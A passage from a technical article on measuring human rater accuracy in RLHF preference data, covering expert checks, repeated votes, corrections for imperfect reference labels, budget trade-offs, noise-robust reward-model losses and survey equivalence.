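Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeats with the more common practice of having an expert check a sample of each rater's votes. In their model, a rater attends to a comparison with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. An attentive rater's vote is like a random draw from the population's preferences. If a share v of attentive raters would choose response A, and the expert would choose it with probability e, the rater and the expert agree with probability

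½ + ½ηc, where c is the average of (2v − 1)(2e − 1).

For repeats, they add a number δ for how much attentive raters waver. Raters then repeat their own choice with probability

½ + ½η(1 − δ).

Suppose attentive raters split 70-30 on every comparison and the expert always sides with the majority, so c is 0.4. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 70% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 66% of the time. With δ = 0.1, the two raters repeat their own choices 95% and 86% of the time, respectively. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 1,500 expert checks or about 110 repeats.

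Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the number of expert checks needed for four preference datasets. On three of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reducing the errors to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checks per rater. Skywork, where most preferences are clear, needed far fewer. The limit is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows exactly how the population would split on each comparison. In the 70-30 example, the limit would be about 430 checks instead of 1,500. Even so, if a rater produces 1,000 votes a week, a weekly assessment would need hundreds of expert judgments, and the developer might as well pay the experts to do the rating.

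The case for repeats is less certain, because the researchers simulated them from the model and assumed that δ was small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some evidence that it may not be. In that 2026 study, ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% when the original preference was slight. Some of the time, people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. But if 68% is typical of attentive raters choosing between two options, δ is 0.64, and the test in the example would need about 1,900 repeats, more than the number of expert checks.

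The formula also assumes either that a rater who skims a comparison once will skim it again, or that the second vote is always careful. If attention varies from one viewing to the next, η² replaces η because both votes have to be attentive. With no wavering, a self-consistency of 90% then means that the rater attends to 89% of comparisons instead of 80%.

Repeated questions alone cannot separate inattention from wavering, because they determine only the product η(1 − δ). Questions that no attentive person could get wrong help separate the two. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, and included pairs of identical responses as well as repeats in reversed order. In its second round, 15 of 16 judgments of identical pairs received a 5 on the five-point scale, and raters were highly consistent on the repeats. Yet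 different raters agreed only weakly on similarity of meaning, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33. This suggests that attentive people were applying different standards.

### How much disagreement is taste?

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these comparisons and assigned causes, often more than one per comparison.

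| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence over 75% of disagreements.

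The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers judged the causes of split votes from the responses and did not ask the raters. A long answer paired with a short one would look like a disagreement about length even if the dissenting rater had clicked the wrong button. The number of split votes also can't show whether raters had different tastes or made mistakes. If four raters had identical tastes and each chose wrongly by mistake on 10% of comparisons, 34% of comparisons would still have a split vote.

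Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many votes reflect no real preference. They compared the scores that the same person gave on similar prompts in PRISM, where people score responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

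Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and people are supposed to score different responses differently. Only 44 pairs matched in prompt, response and model. Some of these scores differed widely. For example, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But 18 of the 44 pairs were greetings and similar pleasantries, which give raters little basis for a preference. The analysis also started from inconsistent cases, so it does not show how often people scored exact repeats consistently.

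The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers' analysis found that four of those differed in how harmful they were. The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

In the paper's most prominent result, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently, by grouping the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

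This measure never compares two answers to the same question. It makes a rater who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a theme look less consistent than one who condemns every prompt on that theme. That may be why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, which describes simulated panels of five raters. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels contained only consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%, while the two counts together would be about 18.6%. The figure could also be 17 prompts out of about 91, if the analysis covered only that many. Some verdicts would change with any smaller group of raters, so a fairer test would compare these results with those from removing half of the raters at random.

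Neither paper shows how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data is due to taste. Measuring that would require repeated votes on ordinary comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies they found persisted among people who had passed attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A rater can be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong, for example by always picking the longer answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is "necessary but not sufficient", since a rater may misread the instructions the same way every time. Repeated questions do set a ceiling on accuracy, as agreement between two raters does. A rater who reverses 10% of choices when asked again can be right at most 95% of the time.

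### Where reference labels come from

Many developers hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary comparisons. For the 2019 project with Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI automatically made test questions from comparisons on which almost all of its trusted raters agreed. The system gave a rater more test questions when it detected a possible drop in the quality of their work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good test questions have near-certain answers and look like ordinary comparisons. In their experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, such questions revealed raters' behavior better than traditional attention checks, which tell people which option to select.

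Test questions become less useful as they are reused. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes the risk that workers will recognize repeated questions from a small pool. It also cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 1,000 votes, that is about 32 questions. The rule comes from research on numerical estimates, such as guessing prices. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, 32 questions leave a standard error of 7 percentage points in the estimated accuracy.

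Expert panels can label ordinary comparisons, including ambiguous ones, but they are expensive and may share the raters' habits. Labels based on checkable answers, such as the result of a calculation or whether a program passes its tests, are more trustworthy but cover only some prompts. Raters who are right about arithmetic 95% of the time may do much worse on medical advice.

### The error of a reference check

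If raters cast one vote on each of n randomly chosen comparisons with reliable reference labels, their accuracy is simply the fraction of votes that match. Its standard error is

SE(p) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 6.1 points for 50 comparisons, 2.2 for 400 and 1.4 for 1,000. The formula does not apply when many raters answer the same few questions. In the earlier dataset with accuracies of 95% and 55%, 20 raters answering the same 50 questions produce 1,000 votes, but the standard error is 3.1 points instead of 1.4. The error is larger because the 50 questions may include too many easy ones.

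Reference labels can be wrong too. With two candidates, suppose that the reference is right with probability g and that its errors are independent of the raters' errors. A vote matches the reference if both are right or both are wrong, so the match rate is

M = pg + (1 − p)(1 − g), which gives p = (M + g − 1)/(2g − 1).

If raters match a 90% accurate reference 74% of the time, for example, their accuracy is (0.74 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 80%. With more than two candidates and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the raters' competence is the chance-corrected match rate divided by the reference's competence, as in the consensus model.

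This is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers, and calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty about how often the grader errs. Adapted to this case, with g estimated from k comparisons that a still better source has checked,

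SE(p) = √(M(1 − M)/n + (2p − 1)²g(1 − g)/k)/(2g − 1).

In the example, 400 votes on different comparisons would give a standard error of 2.0 points with a perfect reference and 2.7 with one known to be 90% accurate. The standard error would rise to 3.5 if the 90% figure were estimated from only 100 checks. With a reference that is only 60% accurate (g = 0.6), the denominator is 0.2, so errors in the match rate become five times as large in the accuracy estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability in AI judges that are barely better than chance.

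The correction fails when experts and raters share mistakes, because their match rate is then too high and the accuracy estimate is too.

### Why agreed test questions are too easy

Scale AI acknowledged that selecting test questions by agreement favors unambiguous comparisons, so the questions no longer represent the whole project. This was acceptable because the aim was to remove dishonest or unqualified raters. However, scores on such questions can greatly overestimate average accuracy.

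In the earlier example, raters are 95% accurate on easy comparisons and 55% accurate on hard ones. Suppose three trusted raters, no more accurate than the rest, answer a random sample, and the developer keeps the comparisons on which all three agree. They agree on 86% of the easy comparisons and 26% of the hard ones, so 77% of the test questions are easy. Ordinary raters match the agreed answers 85% of the time, although their true accuracy is 75%. Requiring five trusted raters to agree makes the answer key more reliable, but it raises the match rate to 92%, even further from the true accuracy.

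Editing the test questions afterwards can add to the bias. For *SemStyle* (2018), a system that writes image captions in different styles, the researchers revised or removed test questions that workers consistently got wrong. They also followed the crowdsourcing platform's advice to add questions on which all three workers agreed. Some of the removed questions were presumably faulty, but a question that most people get wrong for the same reason looks the same as a faulty one. Removing it hides the kind of shared mistake that reference labels are supposed to reveal.

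To estimate average accuracy, a developer should first choose comparisons at random, then obtain a reference label for every one, including those the experts find difficult. Easy test questions are useful for catching careless raters, but the developer should exclude their results from the estimate.

### Combining reference labels with vote splits

A few hundred reference labels can correct an estimate based on many thousands of vote splits. For two candidates and five votes per comparison, the procedure is as follows:

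1. Calculate how common each split is in the whole dataset.
2. Choose comparisons at random within each type of split and get a reference label for each.
3. For each type, find the fraction h of comparisons in which the raters' favorite is right. If the reference has a known error rate, correct h with the formula for an imperfect reference.
4. Convert h into the accuracy of the votes. This is h for a 5-0 split, 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) for 4-1 and 0.6h + 0.4(1 − h) for 3-2.
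5. Average the three accuracies, weighted by how common the splits are.

The earlier dataset with the misleading feature is a good test. That feature made most raters wrong on 15% of comparisons, so the basic formula gives an accuracy of 80% when the true figure is 71%. The table shows the results that accurate reference labels would give, ignoring sampling error.

| Split | Share of dataset | Favorite right if the basic model were true | Favorite right by reference labels | Accuracy of the votes |
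|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 85% | 85% |
| 4-1 | 41.6% | 98.5% | 84% | 70% |
| 3-2 | 25.6% | 80% | 71% | 54% |

The weighted average is 71%. With 100 reference labels for each type of split, its standard error would be 1.5 points.

Reference labels are most useful on unanimous comparisons. If the basic model were true, almost none of 100 reference labels on 5-0 splits would contradict the raters, but in this dataset about 15 would. A wrong majority also affects average accuracy more in a 5-0 split, because all five votes are wrong, compared with three in a 3-2 split. With 200 labels, the estimate's error in this dataset is smallest when about 100 go to 5-0 splits, 80 to 4-1 and 20 to 3-2. A developer who asks experts only to settle close votes would therefore learn little about average accuracy. The reference labels must also be accurate, because if 10% of them are wrong,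 they will contradict 10% of unanimous votes even when the raters are always right.

This procedure is a stratified form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version, which averages the cheap labels over the whole dataset, then adds the average difference between the trusted and cheap labels on the comparisons that have both. The result is right on average even if the cheap labels are biased, and its error is small when the two kinds of label usually agree. The paper also describes a stratified version, which suits cheap labels whose relationship to the trusted ones is nonlinear.

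The splits save the most money when shared mistakes are rare, because the favorite is then usually right. With 200 reference labels spread over the splits in proportion to their frequency, scoring only the votes on those 200 comparisons gives a standard error of 2.0 points in the misleading dataset. Using the splits in the other comparisons as well lowers it to 1.8. In the dataset with accuracies of 95% and 55%, the standard error falls from 1.9 points to 1.2.

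More votes cannot entirely replace reference labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a related limit for training on a mixture of human and AI labels. Unless the two kinds of label carry perfectly correlated signals, the variance of any unbiased method of the usual form shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, however many AI labels there are. Their own method accepts some bias to reduce variance, which is reasonable in training but risky when the purpose is to measure how biased the votes are.

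The reference labels should also come from the same dataset as the votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar problem with AI judges by changing the proportion of good answers in the calibration data. Its own method of converting scores into quality estimates was off by up to 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed within one point. Similarly, a reference's error rate may stay the same across datasets, but the fraction of 5-0 favorites that are right probably will not.

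### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that a developer buys five votes on each of N comparisons and reference labels for n of them, spread over the splits in proportion to their frequency. The squared standard error is then about

V_between/N + V_within/n.

V_between is the variance in accuracy between the types of split, and V_within is the variance that remains among comparisons with the same split. The best ratio is

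n/N = √((V_within × cost of five votes) / (V_between × cost of a reference label)),

up to a maximum of 1, at which every comparison has a reference label. A pilot with 50 to 100 reference labels can provide rough values for both variances.

The table divides a budget that would buy 10,000 votes, assuming a reference label costs as much as 20 votes. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

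| Comparisons with five votes | Reference labels | Accuracies of 95% and 55% | Misleading feature on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 400 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Spending 90% of the budget on votes is the worst choice in both datasets. The best ratio is about four reference labels for every ten comparisons in the uneven dataset, and one reference label for every comparison in the misleading dataset.

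These ratios are much higher than the 5% of trusted labels that *Causal Judge Evaluation* found sufficient at a similar relative price, with each trusted label costing about 16 times as much as an AI judge's score. With 5,000 samples, that share was enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. But a ranking can be correct even when both scores are several points too high, while an accuracy estimate has to be close to the true value.

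A developer who has already bought the votes for training can reuse them at no extra cost, so the whole remaining budget can go to reference labels.

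## Using the accuracy figure to train and test reward models

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher reward to the response that a rater picked. A perfect reward model would disagree with the rater whenever the rater was wrong, so with one vote per comparison it would score p, the raters' accuracy, rather than 100%. A developer who does not know p cannot tell whether a score of 72% is mediocre or nearly perfect.

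### From measured accuracy to true accuracy

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They chose a large set partly to reduce the noise in individual votes. More votes make the average score more precise but don't raise the ceiling on that score.

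The earlier correction for imperfect reference labels also works here, with the votes as the reference. If there are two candidates and the model's errors are independent of the raters', the model's true accuracy follows from its measured accuracy M:

true accuracy = (M + p − 1)/(2p − 1).

Suppose a reward model matches 72% of votes. The basic formula estimates p at 0.836 for the InstructGPT raters. With that value, the model's true accuracy is 83%, about the same as a rater's. If p is 0.75, the model's true accuracy is 94%. An error of one percentage point in p changes the estimate of the model's accuracy by about one point in the first case and almost two in the second.

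The table applies the formula to a hypothetical reward model that matches 72% of the InstructGPT raters' votes. Each row assumes a different correlation between the raters' own errors, which changes the estimate of p.

| Correlation between raters' errors | Raters' accuracy | Reward model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

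Overestimating annotator accuracy, p, makes a reward model look worse than it is, as does an inflated ceiling like the one in *TASTE*. A reward model can match annotators' votes more often than two annotators agree with each other, so the agreement rate is not a ceiling. Two InstructGPT raters agreed 73% of the time, but if p is 0.84, a perfect reward model would match 84% of their votes.

### When the model shares the raters' mistakes

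The correction assumes that the reward model is no more likely to err on comparisons the raters got wrong than on the rest. This is unlikely to hold for a model trained on votes from the same raters, because it learns to predict their wrong votes as well as their right ones. If the raters overrate long answers, the model will too, and the test will count these shared mistakes as successes.

Even a small correlation between a reward model's errors and the raters' errors can greatly inflate the model's estimated accuracy. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, the raters are right 75% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. The model then matches 72% of votes, compared with 65% if the errors were independent. From that 72%, the formula estimates the model's accuracy at 94% instead of 80%.

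Using different raters for the test does not fully solve the problem, because some comparisons are hard for everyone. In the earlier dataset, raters are right 95% of the time on easy comparisons and 55% on hard ones. A reward model that is right 95% of the time on the easy comparisons and 60% on the hard ones has a true accuracy of 77.5%. It matches 71% of votes, so the formula estimates its accuracy at 91.5%, even though neither the model nor the raters copied the other's mistakes. When the types of comparison are known, applying the formula to each type separately avoids this bias.

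The formula sometimes gives an accuracy above 100%, which is a useful warning. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) treats a classifier that beats its ceiling as a sign of a badly estimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring rules, not of superhuman performance. In that study, the estimated share of a classifier's errors that rater disagreement made unavoidable ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator. Inoshita also warns against using the same votes to set the ceiling and to score the model, and so splits each item's raters into two groups.

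A plausible result proves little, though. In the earlier dataset with a misleading feature, the vote splits give p = 0.80, and a reward model that always predicts the raters' favorite matches 80% of votes. The formula therefore gives 100% accuracy for this model, but the model is wrong on 15% of comparisons.

Frick and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The best reward model picked the correct response 69% of the time on average, compared with 46% for a baseline based on response length. A reward model that does well on votes but poorly on these pairs may have learned the raters' habits, or it may just be weak at mathematics.

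### The flip rate in a training loss

An estimate of p can also enter the training of a reward model. When a rater picks response w over response l, the standard Bradley-Terry loss is

L(w, l) = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Suppose each recorded choice has a probability ε of being the reverse of the right one. If every comparison has a definite right answer, this flip rate is ε = 1 − p.

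The simplest way to use the accuracy figure is label smoothing. The loss becomes (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w), where ε is the estimated annotator error rate, so the model should give each recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. With ε = 0.16, training on a single vote can push the rewards of two responses only about 1.7 apart.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that smoothing does not recover the loss that correct labels would have given. Their alternative subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

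L_corrected = [(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)]/(1 − 2ε).

The formula works because its average over the two possible records of a comparison equals the loss on the correct label. If the right answer is w, the record is right with probability 1 − ε, and the two responses swap places in the formula with probability ε. In the average, the L(l, w) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(w, l) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

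Chowdhury and colleagues designed the loss for DPO but note that it also works for reward models. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The denominator, 1 − 2ε, equals 2p − 1, the raters' competence. Compared with perfect raters, raters who are right 75% of the time double this bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many comparisons. At 84% accuracy, it takes about 2.2 times as many.

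### What a wrong flip rate does

Suppose that 80% of votes on some type of comparison go to response A. The standard loss fits a probability of 0.80 for A. The corrected loss fits

(0.80 − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is 0.875 for ε = 0.1 and 1 for ε = 0.2. A probability of 1 requires an infinite gap between the rewards. If ε is larger still, the loss has no minimum, and training can keep lowering it by pushing the rewards further apart. Setting ε too low is safer, because it only leaves part of the noise uncorrected.

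A single average flip rate can be too high for some comparisons and too low for others. In the dataset with accuracies of 95% and 55%, the average flip rate is 0.25. That is far too high for the easy comparisons, where the true rate is 0.05, so the loss has no minimum on them. It is too low for the hard ones, where the true rate is 0.45, so the model gives the better response a probability of only 0.60.

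Setting the flip rate ε to 1 − p can also count the same errors twice, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for the mistakes raters make when two responses are close in quality. If all their errors are of this kind, the standard loss is correct and ε should be 0, even if p is only 0.75. The flip rate should cover only errors that a narrow gap in quality does not explain, such as slips and random clicks. A rater who chooses at random on a tenth of comparisons adds 0.05 to it. The value 1 − p is therefore an upper limit for ε.

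Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that rates of 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. An estimate of p can narrow the range to search. If p is 0.90, for example, there is no reason to try rates above 0.1.

Developers can also assign different probabilities to different votes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a soft-label loss that turns each rater's stated strength of preference into a probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". They object that such numbers are arbitrary. A developer with several votes per comparison can instead measure the probabilities by checking each type of vote split against reference labels. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each label and rater during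 training.

### Measured effects of label noise

Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order. If a share v of votes favors response A and a developer flips a fraction ε of the labels at random, the share becomes ½ + (1 − 2ε)(v − ½). With v = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the share falls to 0.66. The fitted reward gap drops from 2.2 to 0.66, but A still ranks first.

Experiments broadly agree with this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. These percentages are less impressive than they sound because guessing is right half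 the time. A model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 50% would be no better than guessing but would still have kept 71% of its original accuracy.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) separates the two effects more clearly. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH dataset with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Label errors can therefore do a lot of damage to a reward model without lowering its accuracy much.

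These percentages are in addition to the errors already in the data. Wu cites an agreement rate of 63% between researchers and raters on the HH dataset. If both groups were equally accurate, their accuracy under the basic formula would be about 75%. Swapping 30% of the labels would then leave about 40% of all labels wrong.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest reward gaps, the signal almost disappeared. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Human errors are probably more like the first case, since raters find close pairs harder. But Wu reversed all of those labels, whereas raters who cannot tell two responses apart would guess and get about half right.

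Noisier labels also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Each reward model also picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained on 50% swapped labels did no better than picking at random, although the rewards it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more responses. Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than quality itself.

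More data can compensate for some kinds of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The relationship between scale and performance kept the same form, with a slightly looser fit. However, the labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, so the errors were the kind that the standard loss is designed for.

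Errors that depend on the responses are harder to fix. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) simulated label flips that depended on features of the responses and pulled the learned preferences in the wrong direction. The paper's own method had the lowest error in direction, but it was only slightly better than plain DPO (0.566 compared with 0.591). Two other methods found nearly every flipped label, but at most 37% of the labels they flagged were wrong.

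The same difficulty affects published estimates of label noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, to five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. The high figures may partly reflect the classifier's failure to predict the votes. Nor do the low figures show that raters were accurate, because a classifier easily learns mistakes that raters make consistently, and Cleanlab then doesn't flag them.

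Pan and colleagues argue that a single error rate does not suit preference data, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more errors. Their method instead ignores a fixed share of the examples during training, those whose ratings conflict with the ratings of similar responses. This should help with isolated mistakes, but if raters overrate every long answer, the ratings of similar responses will be wrong in the same way and won't conflict.

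### More votes or more comparisons?

A developer can also reduce errors by collecting several votes and keeping the majority choice. With three independent raters and two candidates, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy from 75% to 84%. The gain is smaller when errors are correlated or comparisons differ in difficulty. In the dataset where annotators are 95% accurate on easy comparisons and 55% accurate on hard ones, the majority is right on 99% of the easy comparisons and 57% of the hard ones, for an average of only 78%.

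Even the full gain may not be worth three times the price. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a developer who has a fixed budget of votes to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. The developer takes the majority vote on each item as the right answer and picks the classifier that scores higher. Dorner and Hardt proved that, under their assumptions, one vote per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier once the budget is large enough. A search over almost five billion combinations of settings suggests the same is true for small budgets.

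When comparing two classifiers with a fixed number of votes, collecting one vote per item is always better than taking the majority of three votes on a third as many items. Errors in the votes shrink the measured difference between the classifiers but do not reverse it. If one classifier is more accurate by a margin g, the expected difference in their scores is (2p − 1)g, where p is the annotators' accuracy. Taking the majority of three votes increases this difference by a factor of 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1.5. Spreading the same votes over three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

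For example, suppose that two reward models are right 80% and 85% of the time, raters are right 75% of the time, and all errors are independent. With 1,500 votes, a developer who collects one vote per comparison will pick the worse model about 4% of the time. With three votes on each of 500 comparisons, the risk is about 8%.

The theorem assumes that every item's raters are more likely to be right than wrong, so it excludes comparisons where most people prefer the worse response. It also assumes that votes are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. A reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes can break this second assumption. The worse model may then have the higher expected score, and collecting more items with one vote each will only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Majority votes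 can help if the mistakes are scattered, but not if most raters make them. Dorner and Hardt add that repeated votes on the same items may be better when new items are expensive, and they leave choices among more than two options as an open problem.

The result is about testing, but a similar calculation applies to training. By the error bound for the corrected loss, one vote on each of 3,000 comparisons is better than a majority of three on each of 1,000, again because taking the majority increases competence by a factor of less than √3. Dorner and Hardt cite experiments that also favor single labels for fine-tuning language models, but they cite older ones in which repeated labels worked better for decision trees when the labels were very noisy.

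Developers still need repeated votes on some items. They can use single votes to rank two reward models without knowing p, but they cannot calculate an agreement rate or a vote split without several votes on the same item. Without p, they cannot convert either model's score into a true accuracy. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where the exact error rate matters more than the ranking, and recommend collecting several votes on a small sample at the start to improve the instructions and the choice of raters.

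That sample can be small. If p is 0.75 and the six assumptions hold, five votes on each of about 500 randomly chosen comparisons give a standard error of one percentage point. A developer collecting 50,000 votes would use 5% of them for this sample and could use the rest to collect one vote per comparison.

### How many raters is a model worth?

Survey equivalence avoids p altogether. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Survey Equivalence*, define it as the number of raters whose combined votes would predict another rater's vote as well as the model does. Calculating it requires several votes per comparison:

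1. Hold out one rater's vote on each comparison.
2. Combine the votes of k other raters into a prediction, for example by majority, and score it against the held-out vote.
3. Repeat this with different raters and average the scores, for every k the data allow.
4. Score the model against the same kind of held-out vote and find the k with the same score, interpolating between whole numbers.

If comparisons are equally hard and raters are right 75% of the time with independent errors, one rater matches another's vote 62.5% of the time, a majority of three matches it 67% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. A reward model that matches 72% of votes therefore does about as well as a majority of 8.5 raters. If raters are instead right 83.6% of the time, one rater matches another 72.6% of the time, so the same model does slightly worse than a single rater. The developer can make this comparison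 directly from the votes, without estimating either accuracy.

The number of raters a model is equivalent to depends on how the raters' votes are combined and scored. In a simulated example, Resnick and colleagues got 4.31 raters by taking the majority vote and counting matches, but 1.96 with their preferred method. That method predicts the probability of the next vote from what followed the same votes on other items, then scores that probability instead of a simple match. Combining the votes badly makes the raters look less accurate than they are, which inflates the number of raters the model appears to match.

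They also applied the preferred method to three real datasets. A classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia was equivalent to 7.63 raters, and one for the credibility of news events was equivalent to 0.48. The third dataset is closest to preference data, because people chose between two images from Reddit. Knowing which image had the higher net score on Reddit was equivalent to 2.39 raters, even though hundreds or thousands of users might have seen each image.

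Resnick and colleagues argue that once a classifier predicts a rater better than another rater can, relying on a single human judgment is hard to defend. This makes sense when the aim is to learn what people prefer, but a high survey equivalence can mislead when the aim is factual accuracy. In the dataset with the misleading feature, a reward model that always predicts the raters' favorite would beat a panel of any size but still be wrong on 15% of comparisons.
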